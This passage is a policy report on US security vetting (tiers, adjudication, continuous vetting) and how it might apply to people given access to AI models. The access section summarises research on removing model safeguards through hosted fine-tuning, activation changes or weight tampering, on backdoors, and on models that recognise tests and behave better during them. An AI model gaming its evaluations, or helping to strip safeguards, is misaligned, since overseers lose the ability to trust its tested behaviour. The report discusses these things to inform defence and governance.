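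### The merger into Low, Moderate and High

The government is now combining the two scales. Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, three tiers will replace the five. Interior Business Center's *The Federal Personnel Vetting Investigative Standards* shows how they correspond:

| New tier | Replaces | Posts and clearances | Early price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tier 1 | Low risk, non-sensitive | $197 |
| Moderate | Tiers 2 and 3 | Moderate-risk public trust; noncritical-sensitive; Confidential, Secret and L | $845 |
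| High | Tiers 4 and 5 | High-risk public trust; critical-sensitive and special-sensitive; Top Secret, SCI and Q | $6,000 |

The Moderate price is much higher than the earlier $455, but it includes an average share of the interviews and foreign checks that DCSA used to bill case by case. An old Tier 3 investigation that needed both cost $2,501. Agencies with many simple cases pay more under the new pricing. The price also rises by about a third for high-risk public trust posts, but by only 2% for posts that need a Top Secret clearance.

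Once the merger is complete, the procurement official and an intelligence analyst will undergo the same tier of investigation. The depth of the check will depend on how much damage the person in the post could do, whether or not the work involves secrets. This makes the American system easier to adapt to model weights, since a developer could use one scale for all its staff without first deciding whether each post concerns national security.

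Few people have yet had one of the new investigations. In April 2026 the FBI became the first body approved to conduct them, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which covers April to June. The council, which runs the reform, reported that four more bodies were seeking approval, although elsewhere in the report it counted two as having already changed over. All of them must offer the new investigations by the end of September 2027. DCSA, which handles nearly all the cases, planned to keep selling the five old tiers throughout fiscal 2027 and offer the new ones only to a limited number of early customers.

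A single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire is also due to replace the three forms, which have been used for more than thirty years. DCSA began using it in April 2026, and the government collected just over 300 questionnaires in the following three months. The council wants all vetting to use it by September 2027.

The reform's past delays give some reason to doubt these dates. The council first planned to finish the whole programme by the end of fiscal 2026 and now expects to finish two years later. The delay comes partly from the computer system meant to support the programme, which the Defense Department originally expected to complete in 2019. Czyz found that between April 2025 and January 2026 the council had postponed at least 46% of the milestones that depended on that system.

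### Adjudication, mitigation and appeal

Investigators only gather information. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, explains that a trained adjudicator in the hiring or sponsoring agency decides whether to trust the applicant. For most public trust posts, the adjudicator applies the civil service's rules on suitability. For clearances and sensitive posts, the standard is Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the *Personnel Vetting Policy Index* dates to June 2017.

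SEAD 4's thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each guideline lists conditions that raise a concern and conditions that can mitigate it.

Suppose an applicant for the server post has $40,000 in unpaid debt, which raises a concern under the financial guideline. The adjudicator may set that concern aside if the debt came from something largely outside the applicant's control, such as a medical emergency, and the applicant has acted responsibly and is repaying it. The concern is much harder to mitigate if the applicant ran up the debt by gambling and left it off the SF-86. The omission also raises a second concern, under the personal conduct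 guideline.

The adjudicator then weighs the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, whether the conduct is likely to happen again and whether it leaves the applicant open to pressure. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. Two of the guidelines, on handling protected information and on using information technology, apply to an AI developer almost unchanged. An engineer who had copied confidential code from a former employer would raise concerns under both, even with no criminal record.

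Agencies can still reach different results on the same facts. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another would not because their missions differ, and that some agencies also require a polygraph test or a medical or psychological examination. By mid-2026, 39 agencies used a service that adjudicates straightforward cases automatically, against a target of 68 agencies.

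A refused applicant has firmer rights in the United States than in Britain. Under Executive Order 12968, anyone an agency finds ineligible for classified access should receive a written explanation, as detailed as national security allows. They may ask for the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing and appear in person. They may then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Agency heads can withhold these procedures when using them would damage national security. An older order from 1960 provides appeals for people who work in industry.

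These rights extend to applicants, whereas Britain's independent appeals panel hears only from people already in post or under contract. A scheme on American lines would therefore give an outside researcher like Ruth Hallam reasons and a hearing if a developer's vetting body refused her. However, the American procedure depends on an order that binds the agency, and a private developer would have to commit to something similar voluntarily.

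### How long it takes

American investigations have become much faster since 2025. The figures below are averages, in days, from the Performance Accountability Council. Until this year the council left out the slowest tenth of cases, a method Congress established in 2004.

| Measure | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, fastest 90%, July–September 2025 | 68 | 157 |
| Investigation only, fastest 90%, April–June 2026 | 49 | 67 |
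| Investigation only, all cases, April–June 2026 | 57 | 82 |
| Whole process, fastest 90%, January–March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Target for the whole process | 40 | 75 |

The slowest tenth of cases adds 15 days to the average high-risk investigation, so some people must wait far longer than 82 days. The whole process takes roughly twice as long as the council wants, partly because of adjudication and paperwork. DCSA sends back about 3% of applications because of missing fingerprints, incomplete forms or the wrong investigation level, and correcting each one takes an average of 12.5 days.

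Further improvement is uncertain. DCSA's backlog fell from 259,000 cases to 101,000 in a year and a half, but rose to 121,000 between April and June 2026, and the council warned that investigations could slow down as a result. GAO also found that more than 60% of the figures the Director of National Intelligence used to oversee clearances in fiscal 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete.

Most people start work before the full result arrives. Once the quickest and most informative record checks come back, an agency may make a preliminary determination and let the person begin, sometimes with temporary access to classified information. In the spring of 2026, this step took about 11 days for moderate-risk posts and 24 for high-risk ones. The agency can withdraw its permission if the investigation later finds a problem, which works well enough for a post where harm builds up slowly. It would protect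 model weights poorly, because an engineer who copied them in the fourth week would still have the copy when investigators began to find reasons for doubt in their interviews in the eighth.

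## Continuous vetting under Trusted Workforce 2.0

A background investigation covers only what happened before it ended. Until recently, the US government usually reinvestigated people with a Top Secret clearance after five years and people with a Secret clearance after ten. In between, it relied mainly on them and their colleagues to report trouble, though a person with something to hide has little reason to report it. If the server engineer at the federal laboratory passed a Tier 3 investigation in 2016, started gambling in 2018 and owed $60,000 by 2020, the next routine investigation would not begin until 2026.

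If a problem is equally likely to start at any point in the cycle and nobody reports it, the average wait until the next investigation is half the interval. That is five years for a Secret clearance and two and a half years for Top Secret.

Continuous vetting replaces this wait with automated record checks that run for as long as the person holds the post or clearance. It also saves work. The government had a backlog of about 725,000 investigations in April 2018, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). ODNI's *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting* (2020), a memo issued jointly with OPM, allowed agencies to stop reinvestigating people at Tiers 3 and 5 after enrolling them in a continuous vetting programme that met minimum standards.

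### What the government checks, and how often

The memo lists the sources that such a programme must cover. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Source | What it might show about the engineer |
|---|---|
| Criminal records | An arrest for fraud in another state |
| Terrorism records | A match with a known suspect |
| Foreign travel | A trip the engineer did not report |
| Suspicious financial activity | Large cash deposits that a bank reported |
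| Credit bureaus | Missed loan payments |
| Public records | A court judgment, lien or bankruptcy |
| Eligibility records | Another agency's decision to suspend a clearance |
| The agency's own information | A security violation, a disciplinary case, a colleague's report or unusual computer use |

ODNI also requires checks on conduct at work and interviews with the person. When it released the memo in 2021, it blacked out how often each check must run, so the public does not know whether a credit search happens daily or monthly. Agencies told GAO that they now get "real-time" information, but this can't be literally true of every source, because a missed loan payment reaches a credit file only when the lender reports it.

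Criminal record checks come closest to real time because of Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints and sends a notice if police later submit a matching set after an arrest. Contractors are joining it in three phases, according to the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security. The first phase covers people whose fingerprints have been on file since May 2018, the second goes back to June 2010, and the third covers everyone else.

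Some enrolled staff undergo fewer checks than others. The programme has several "maturity states", and staff in the higher ones are checked against more sources, as the job-board article *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* explains. The Performance Accountability Council planned to start moving non-sensitive public trust staff up to state 1.5 in March 2026 and to finish in December.

### One alert from start to finish

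The laboratory enrols the engineer using the personal details and signed releases from the security questionnaire. Three years later, a creditor wins a $40,000 court judgment against the engineer. An automated search of public records finds the judgment, matches it to the engineer's details and generates an alert.

An analyst first has to validate the alert. The court judgment might belong to somebody with the same name, or the engineer might already have declared the debt. If the alert is genuine and new, the analyst decides how urgent it is, since an unpaid debt can usually wait longer than an arrest for espionage.

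An investigator then obtains the court file and asks the engineer for an explanation. An adjudicator judges the answers against the same thirteen guidelines used for the original clearance. ODNI allows agencies to close an alert by taking no action, by attaching a condition or waiver to the person's eligibility, or by suspending or revoking it. If the engineer is repaying a debt responsibly, the agency will probably take no action. In a more serious case, it may suspend the clearance at once and revoke it later, subject to the engineer's usual rights to notice and appeal.

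Agencies can also use an alert to offer help, such as debt advice or treatment for gambling. This help is more useful while the engineer owes $5,000 than after the debt has grown large enough to make a bribe tempting. The 2020 memo allows agencies, with prior written approval, to develop yearly appraisals to identify people who need support.

Many public trust staff have no clearance that an agency could suspend. According to the Performance Accountability Council, OPM finished a regulation in June 2026 that clarifies how agencies may judge an employee's suitability throughout their career. Pedersen (2026), in *Agencies have a new question to answer about employee misconduct*, describes the new rules as another way to act on misconduct that continuous vetting uncovers, but doubts that every agency is ready to use them.

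### The end of periodic reinvestigation

DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, but is still completing those already ordered. Few agencies were still ordering reinvestigations. The Performance Accountability Council counted 7,716 between January and March 2025 but only 73 between April and June 2026. According to NISPPAC, the Department of Energy now reinvestigates someone only if it cannot otherwise resolve an alert or something the person has reported.

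DCSA (2026) announced in May that all contractor staff with national security eligibility must still update their questionnaire every five years, whatever their level. Automated searches work badly with an old address or a former surname, and ExecutiveGov reports that DCSA expects the updates to reduce delays in finding people.

Continuous vetting may still miss problems that a periodic reinvestigation would have found. A Top Secret reinvestigation normally included interviews with people who knew the clearance holder, and a neighbour might mention heavy drinking that had never led to an arrest. Automated searches cannot detect this. The American system now depends more than British aftercare does on whether problems appear in a database, and less on clearance holders being honest and managers being watchful.

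Enrolment is well behind schedule for staff outside national security. These are the Performance Accountability Council's figures:

| Quarter | Whole target population | Non-sensitive public trust staff |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 72% | 27% |
| October–December 2025 | 74% | 34% |
| January–March 2026 | 74% | 35% |
| April–June 2026 | 78% | 54% |

Agencies had already enrolled their national security staff in continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. The council wanted all public trust staff enrolled by September 2025, but only 27% were by then, and it now expects to be mostly finished by the end of 2026. The percentage should rise partly because agencies are enrolling more people, above all at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and partly because they are recounting a workforce that has shrunk. DCSA is due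 to offer continuous vetting to low-risk staff, the last group, by September 2027, and the council plans to have everyone enrolled by September 2028.

The council rates this part of the reform "Poor", the second-lowest of its five grades, because improvements to continuous vetting are late. DCSA retired the old check when 46% of public trust staff were not yet enrolled in the new one, so unless an exception applies to them, nobody routinely rechecks them until they are.

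Enrolment figures overstate how many people the government is checking. GAO reported in 2025 that DCSA's director had confirmed that some enrolled public trust staff were not undergoing continuous vetting. It also found that agencies varied in the extent to which they checked enrolled people against every source.

### What is known about results

GAO surveyed 45 agencies that together employ about 80% of federal staff, and at least 31 said that continuous vetting or a related automated check had reduced risk, saved money or helped in some other way. They most valued getting information sooner. The survey recorded the agencies' own impressions, so it does not show how many problems the checks caught that a manager would have missed.

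Czyz told Congress that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Some of the increase is due to more people being enrolled. Following up on alerts takes investigators' time, and the Performance Accountability Council names this work as one reason DCSA's backlog grew again in the spring of 2026.

DHS has given the most detailed breakdown. It handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them, according to Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*. DHS classed 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2%, or roughly 10,000 alerts, as high. The department's total was five times the figure Czyz gave for the whole government a year earlier, so the two figures probably measure different things. DHS may be including every automatic notice, while Czyz's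 figure covers only alerts that somebody had to review.

None of these figures shows how many alerts were valid. A high-risk alert may concern the wrong person, while a low-risk one may correctly report a small debt. The council's quarterly report covers enrolment in detail but gives neither the share of valid alerts nor how much earlier they reveal a problem. The averages of five years and two and a half years are only a rough upper limit on the time saved, since some people would have reported the problem themselves.

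Better data may be hard to get because the existing records are poor. GAO checked clearance data from seven agencies for the third quarter of fiscal 2024 and found that 86% of the continuous vetting data was inaccurate or incomplete. Czyz said in February that GAO expected to publish two reviews of continuous vetting in the autumn.

Contractors have complained about the lack of data too. At the committee's meeting on 2 September 2026, LaToya Coleman of the defence contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes, as Jamison reported. Employers do not know how long an alert should take to resolve. This matters to a large workforce, because DCSA has enrolled nearly a million contractor staff, about a quarter of its total. (Jamison gives 948,000 and ClearanceJobs 984,000 for the same meeting.)

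DCSA replied that some people are hard to reach because they have changed employers or left their posts. According to ClearanceJobs, the contractors suggested involving the company's security officer earlier, since that officer usually knows whether the person still works there and how to contact them. DCSA said it was developing better figures on how it manages and resolves alerts. The complaint had also come up in an earlier GAO survey, in which an estimated 35% of contractors had trouble getting information about investigations that followed an alert.

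An unresolved alert can harm someone who has done nothing wrong. If an AI developer used a similar system, an engineer who shared a name with someone who had gone bankrupt might lose access to a project while somebody sorted out the mistake. The developer would need a deadline for resolving alerts and a person the engineer could ask about progress.

### The unfinished computer system

Continuous vetting still runs on old computer systems. The Defense Department began building their replacement, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), in 2016. The year before, two security breaches at OPM had compromised personnel vetting files on more than 22 million people. Any organisation that collects such files for continuous vetting, including a private AI developer, takes on the same risk.

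The department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the old systems by the end of fiscal 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031, according to Czyz. It paused development in 2024 and now focuses on modernising the old systems instead of replacing them entirely, with plans to finish in fiscal 2027. GAO considers the cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, partly because managers have not worked out which delayed tasks would hold up the whole project. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

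DCSA is also turning to AI. An official quoted in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. Sorting low-risk alerts would be an obvious use, though wrongly closing an alert could hide a rare case of real risk.

### What record checks miss

Automated record checks cover a person's life outside work and detect only what is recorded in a database. If a foreign intelligence officer befriends the engineer, or the engineer becomes convinced that everyone should have the model's weights, there may be no arrest, debt or court case to find. A payment in cash or cryptocurrency may not appear in a credit file either.

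American databases also contain less information about people who live elsewhere. If Ruth Hallam worked on an American developer's model from her British university, a search of US court and credit records would probably find nothing about her, even if she had gone bankrupt in Leeds. An empty result would be weaker evidence of reliability for her than for an engineer who had spent twenty years in Ohio.

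Outside databases also don't show what people do with the systems they can access. An engineer could copy a model's weights without affecting their credit score or criminal record. ODNI therefore requires agencies to add their own information on security incidents and, through user activity monitoring, on what people do on government computers. An AI developer would similarly have to supply its own logs of what people do with its models.

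## What a person can do with fine-tuning, activation and weight access

A developer can log only what happens on machines it controls, so how much it sees depends on the kind of access it grants. It can record everything Ruth Hallam sends through its interface, but it can't record what she does with a copy of the model on her university's machines.

Researchers classify access to AI models in different ways. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists five kinds: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and receiving background information such as the training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels. Black-box access lets a person question the model and see its answers, grey-box access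 adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access lets the person see all the activations and change them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a separate "outside-the-box" category for source code, documents and logs.

These labels are too loose to serve as vetting levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts the weights as part of white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues describe white-box evaluators who can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. If a developer required an interview for everyone with "white-box access", the rule could cover both people who can take a copy of the model and people who can only use it through the developer's interface. A clearer approach is to name what the person can do and then ask the same four questions each time.

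| Kind of access | Can the person remove safeguards? | Can the developer withdraw it? | Can the developer log its use? | What can the person carry away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | No, but some prompts get round them | Yes | Yes | Answers |
| Output probabilities | No, but some prompts get round them | Yes | Yes | Answers and clues to the model's size and design |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Often, at least in part | Yes | Yes, but harmful training data can look harmless | Answers from the altered model |
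| Reading activations | No, but the readings may expose weak points | Yes | Yes | Recordings and stronger clues to the design |
| Changing activations | Yes, while the change lasts | Yes | Yes | The same, plus answers from the altered model |
| Reading weights in place | No, unless the person may also change them | Yes | Yes, if the developer controls the room or software | Results, notes and knowledge of the design |
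| Holding a copy of the weights | Yes | No | No | The whole model |

Withdrawing access stops only future use, so the developer can close Hallam's account but cannot take back the answers and recordings she has already saved.

### Queries and output probabilities

Bucknall and Trager found that most tests of what models can do and how safely they behave required only sampling their answers to queries, preferably after some fine-tuning. But nobody can try every possible prompt, and Charnock and colleagues consider queries alone unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

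Output probabilities make rare behaviour easier to find. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer to a certain question. Hallam could ask the question 1,000 times and have a 37% chance of never seeing that answer, because 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. If the interface shows her the probability of each possible word, she can see the 0.001 after a single query.

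A person who analyses enough of the probabilities may also be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture, according to Charnock and colleagues. A competitor might value this information, but it does not let anyone run the model.

### Hosted fine-tuning

A model may fail at a dangerous task only because nobody has trained it to attempt the task. Evaluators therefore use fine-tuning to estimate what a determined user could get the model to do. Hallam might have a more modest purpose, such as training a model on 1,000 corrected answers to see whether it stops making a certain kind of mistake.

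A person can use the same access to weaken the model's safeguards. A model refuses harmful requests largely because its developer trained it to, and further training can undo this. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that attackers can do this by uploading specially prepared data, without access to the weights. In one experiment on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, such an attack got past four layers of defence, including data screening and tests of the finished model.

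*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that even harmless training data can also weaken safeguards by accident. A complete log of Hallam's uploads might therefore contain nothing suspicious. Even if the developer noticed the damage, it might not know which examples had caused it, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out. The developer would have to test how the altered model behaves as well as check the training data.

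A provider can easily withdraw hosted fine-tuning, and OpenAI has been doing so. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start new training. Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base models. Hallam, as a new customer, would now need a special arrangement.

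Even when AI companies offered fine-tuning, they rarely offered it for their strongest models. In November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model. OpenAI offered it for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini but not for GPT-5. Google's options included Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time.

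### Reading and changing activations

Reading activations lets a researcher look at a calculation partway through. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer. The result shows which words ranked highest at that point. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. If "Canberra" ranked highest in the middle layers, something went wrong later in the calculation. If it didn't rank highest in any layer, the model may never have learned the fact.

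A recording of a model's activations can be larger than the model itself and still be useless as a copy. An invented model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers per token, would produce a million numbers per token, or 2 megabytes at two bytes each. An answer of 300 tokens would produce 600 megabytes, and 5,000 such answers would produce 3 terabytes. A typical model of this shape would have roughly 120 billion weights, which take up 240 gigabytes. Hallam's recording would be more than twelve times as large, but she could not use it to answer new questions.

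However, activations carry information about the weights. The single unit in the earlier example gave 4 for the numbers 2 and 3, and 0.5 for 1 and 0. Someone who did not know its weights could work them out from these readings. The second reading shows that the first weight is 0.5, so the first reading gives the other weight as (4 − 2 × 0.5) ÷ 3 = 1. Charnock and colleagues warn that a person with full access to activations and other internal signals might recover parts of a model, possibly even its weights. Recovering a whole model this way would take a huge number of exact readings from every layer. A developer can prevent it by returning activations only from the layers Hallam needs, or by returning only the results of her analysis.

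To find out whether an activation caused the wrong answer or merely accompanied it, Hallam has to change the activation as well as read it. She might set the unit whose activation was 4 to zero, run the question again and see whether the answer changes. Changing activations can also have direct safety uses. *OrigaMI* (2026), which presents software for serving models to researchers, gives the example of a program that checks one layer for a warning sign and, if it finds one, alters a later layer so that the model refuses the request.

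People can also use activation access to weaken safeguards. Changing activations leaves the weights as they were, so the effect lasts only while somebody keeps applying the change, and the developer can see each time they do. The risk is therefore easier to manage than that of an altered copy on somebody else's computer.

Researchers already read and change models' activations remotely. *eDIF* (2025) reports on a trial of a shared European service that let them do this without running a large model on their own machines. The service sometimes froze, and limited bandwidth slowed some of the work, but every participant wanted to keep using it. The trial shows that remote access is practical for research, but not that it would stop someone trying to steal a model.

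### Weights in place and weights in hand

Some research requires access to the weights themselves, such as research on how a model stores a fact. Hallam could do this without taking a copy of the weights. Apollo Research, summarising a 2024 paper, suggests software that lets an evaluator run analyses on a model's internals but not copy them. It also suggests a secure room like those where governments keep classified papers. Charnock and colleagues think the software still needs to become faster and less cumbersome before developers can rely on it at scale.

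If these controls work, Hallam leaves with only her results and what she can remember, which might include the number of layers in the model but not its 120 billion weights. The developer relies on the room and the software as well as her honesty.

Once Hallam has a copy of the weights, the developer depends on her honesty and on her university's computer security. The developer could require her by contract to delete the file after six months, but it could not check that no other copy existed. A thief might also take the weights from the university without her knowledge, and even the most thorough vetting of her would not prevent this.

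*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot then recall them or see how people use them. Private copies carry the same risks on a smaller scale, because one leak can make them public. The paper adds that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Hallam may be unable to do much harm with the weights herself, but a foreign intelligence service that obtained them from her could.

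A person who has the weights can usually remove the safeguards. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with published weights, including five with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74. These models had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading ones, so the exact scores may not apply to larger models.

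Better defences may come, but Hossain and colleagues found that existing ones largely failed under systematic testing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on a different approach, building safety into a model's earliest training. Much of the tamper resistance that earlier work credited to this approach could have come from an unrelated technical feature of the models.

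The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a model's published weights may also help people find flaws in similar closed models. A copy of an older model could therefore help someone attack its successor. Before sharing any weights, a developer should at least test how the model behaves after tampering. Few developers report such tests, even for models whose weights they publish. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, that was reported by its developer to have been tested against hostile fine-tuning before release.

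### Why deeper access is not always more dangerous

The lowest and highest levels of access are easy to rank, because a person with a copy of the weights can do almost everything that a person with ordinary queries can, and much more. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly concludes that malicious use becomes more likely as access increases. Its findings come from working groups, interviews and a survey, so they reflect expert opinion rather than measurements.

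The intermediate levels of access are harder to rank. Hallam could weaken a model's safeguards through hosted fine-tuning without seeing its internals, whereas reading activations would teach her far more about how the model works but leave its safeguards intact. A developer that mainly fears misuse should worry more about fine-tuning, but activations may be the greater concern for one that fears a competitor will learn its design.

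Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn against assuming that what people can do with a model grows in proportion to their access, and note that a person may be able to infer one part of a model from another. Two kinds of access can likewise allow more together than separately. A researcher who can both fine-tune a model and read its activations can compare the activations before and after fine-tuning to see what the training changed. A developer that approved these requests a year apart, each on its own merits, might never consider what they allow in combination.

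### What research loses when a developer refuses

Without probabilities, Hallam would need many more queries to measure rare behaviour. Without fine-tuning, she could not test what a model might learn to do, and without activations, she could not examine the internal processing that produced its wrong answers. Bucknall and Trager found in 2023 that limited access strongly influenced what researchers chose to study, and that some had dropped projects that needed the most capable models.

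Access to a model's internals matters more with newer models. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Such a model could look safe in every answer it gave, but its activations might show that it had recognised the test. Interpretability methods are still developing, and the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about how much these methods would improve.

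Outside researchers seldom get this level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues believe that developers could safely allow more by combining technical controls, contracts and measures from other industries, such as personnel screening. Their argument supports some vetting, since research may benefit more from a check that lets a developer give Hallam access than from no checks and no access.

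### The same access to a different model

The danger depends only partly on the depth of access. A person who can only type questions may still be able to do a great deal of harm if the model is very capable. Much then depends on whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Developers sometimes give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, or switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. Evaluators need this to tell whether a model cannot do something or merely declines to. Charnock and colleagues class both arrangements as black-box access, the shallowest level of pre-release access. But they warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack, and this would not require fine-tuning, activations or weights.

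Developers have given outside testers this kind of access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the deepest access OpenAI gave outside testers included letting them query a model with its safety filters off and query a version not trained to avoid harmful answers. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* notes that METR has publicly said it tested GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release.

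*Model access for third-parties* lists two separate reasons why outsiders can do less with a model than the developer's staff: the staff can use models before release, and they can use them without safeguards. An unreleased model may have full safeguards, and a developer may switch off the filters on a model that the public already uses. Giving access to an unreleased model adds the risk that a leak will help competitors, and outsiders have had no chance to prepare for what the model can do. Removing the safeguards adds the risk that somebody will immediately use the model for harm.

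Suppose Hallam asks for the weights of a small model that anyone can already download, while a colleague asks to send text to the developer's strongest unreleased model with its safeguards off. If vetting depended only on the depth of access, Hallam would face the stricter check, even though her request adds almost no risk and her colleague's could immediately help someone do serious harm. The developer would need to record which model each person wants, and whether its safeguards are on, before deciding how thoroughly to vet them.

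### Knowledge that leaves in someone's head

An engineer who knows why one training method works and another fails could resign, return the laptop and explain this to a competitor the next week, leaving nothing unusual in the developer's logs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) calls this kind of knowledge "algorithmic insights". The term covers new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, from the design of a model to ways of training and running it.

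Insights into training methods can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so after a year the same computers could do about 2.8 times as much. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without these could still sell the method to someone who has them.

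An important idea can be harder to contain than a set of weights, which is an enormous file in a known place. The idea may fit into a few sentences and exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Someone could give one away without realising it.

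Working with 20 experts on AI and security, RAND identified 44 ways of obtaining such knowledge. The experts judged that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could use several of these, including exploiting former employees. They considered the most serious kind of threat to be human intelligence, which covers bribery, seduction and getting people to talk. These are the judgements of a small group, and RAND did not estimate how much damage any particular theft would do.

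The main defence RAND describes is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know a whole method. One team might know how to prepare the data and another how to train on it. This extends the need-to-know principle from files to ideas, and it has a similar drawback. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and strict compartments would make this harder.

RAND sets out five security levels for insights, each matched to a more capable attacker. The first two consist mainly of ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds screening of new staff, and level 4 adds monitoring for insider risk and strict rules on foreign travel. Level 5 is meant to resist the most important operations of the most capable states. It requires people to have a government clearance or an equivalent check before working on certain insights. They may not do this work remotely, and some might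 have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a level for any company, and they expect some measures at levels 4 and 5 to require government help.

A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it expects attackers to target the weights. But if such a company vetted only the people who can open the weights file, it would miss the researchers who design its training methods.

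## Vetting for AI access as proposed and as practised

RAND's five levels for protecting training methods follow an earlier set for model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defined security levels SL1 to SL5 by the attackers a system can probably keep out. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops most professional hackers looking for an easy target, and SL3 stops criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. SL4 stops the routine operations of leading state hacking groups, which can each run more than a hundred a year. SL5 stops the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority, a level RAND thought nobody could achieve in 2024.

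A security level describes a whole system, whereas SC or Tier 5 describes the check on one person. A company at SL3 employs accountants, researchers and server engineers, and it cannot determine from the level alone how deeply to vet each of them. RAND addresses this only in part, through the staff measures it attaches to each level.

### What RAND wants companies to do about their staff

RAND includes no background checks at SL1 or SL2. Staff receive security training, and at SL2 the security team sends them fake phishing emails to find out who needs more training. SL2 does not have to withstand insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

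Checks begin at SL3, where the company runs a background check on every employee and puts anyone with access to the weights or another sensitive system through "extensive screening" every six months. Over ten years, the longest an SC clearance can last, that is about twenty screenings. RAND specifies how often the company must screen people but not how thoroughly, so a company could meet the requirement by repeating a criminal record search or by conducting a full set of interviews each time.

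RAND also limits how many people may have each kind of access at SL3. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. The limits get stricter as access deepens, but the screening doesn't, since the 20 people who can copy the model get the same six-monthly check as the 100 who can't. Some experts RAND consulted thought the weights could not be secure unless the total number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

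RAND's SL4 calls for an insider threat programme that covers everyone with access to internal systems and is as strong as the one US agencies must have for classified information. People with direct access to the weights would come under something like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the Defense Department uses for those who work with nuclear weapons. This would involve some monitoring of the employees and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also suggests occasional integrity tests. It concedes that nobody knows how well these tests predict behaviour, though some have deterred misconduct.

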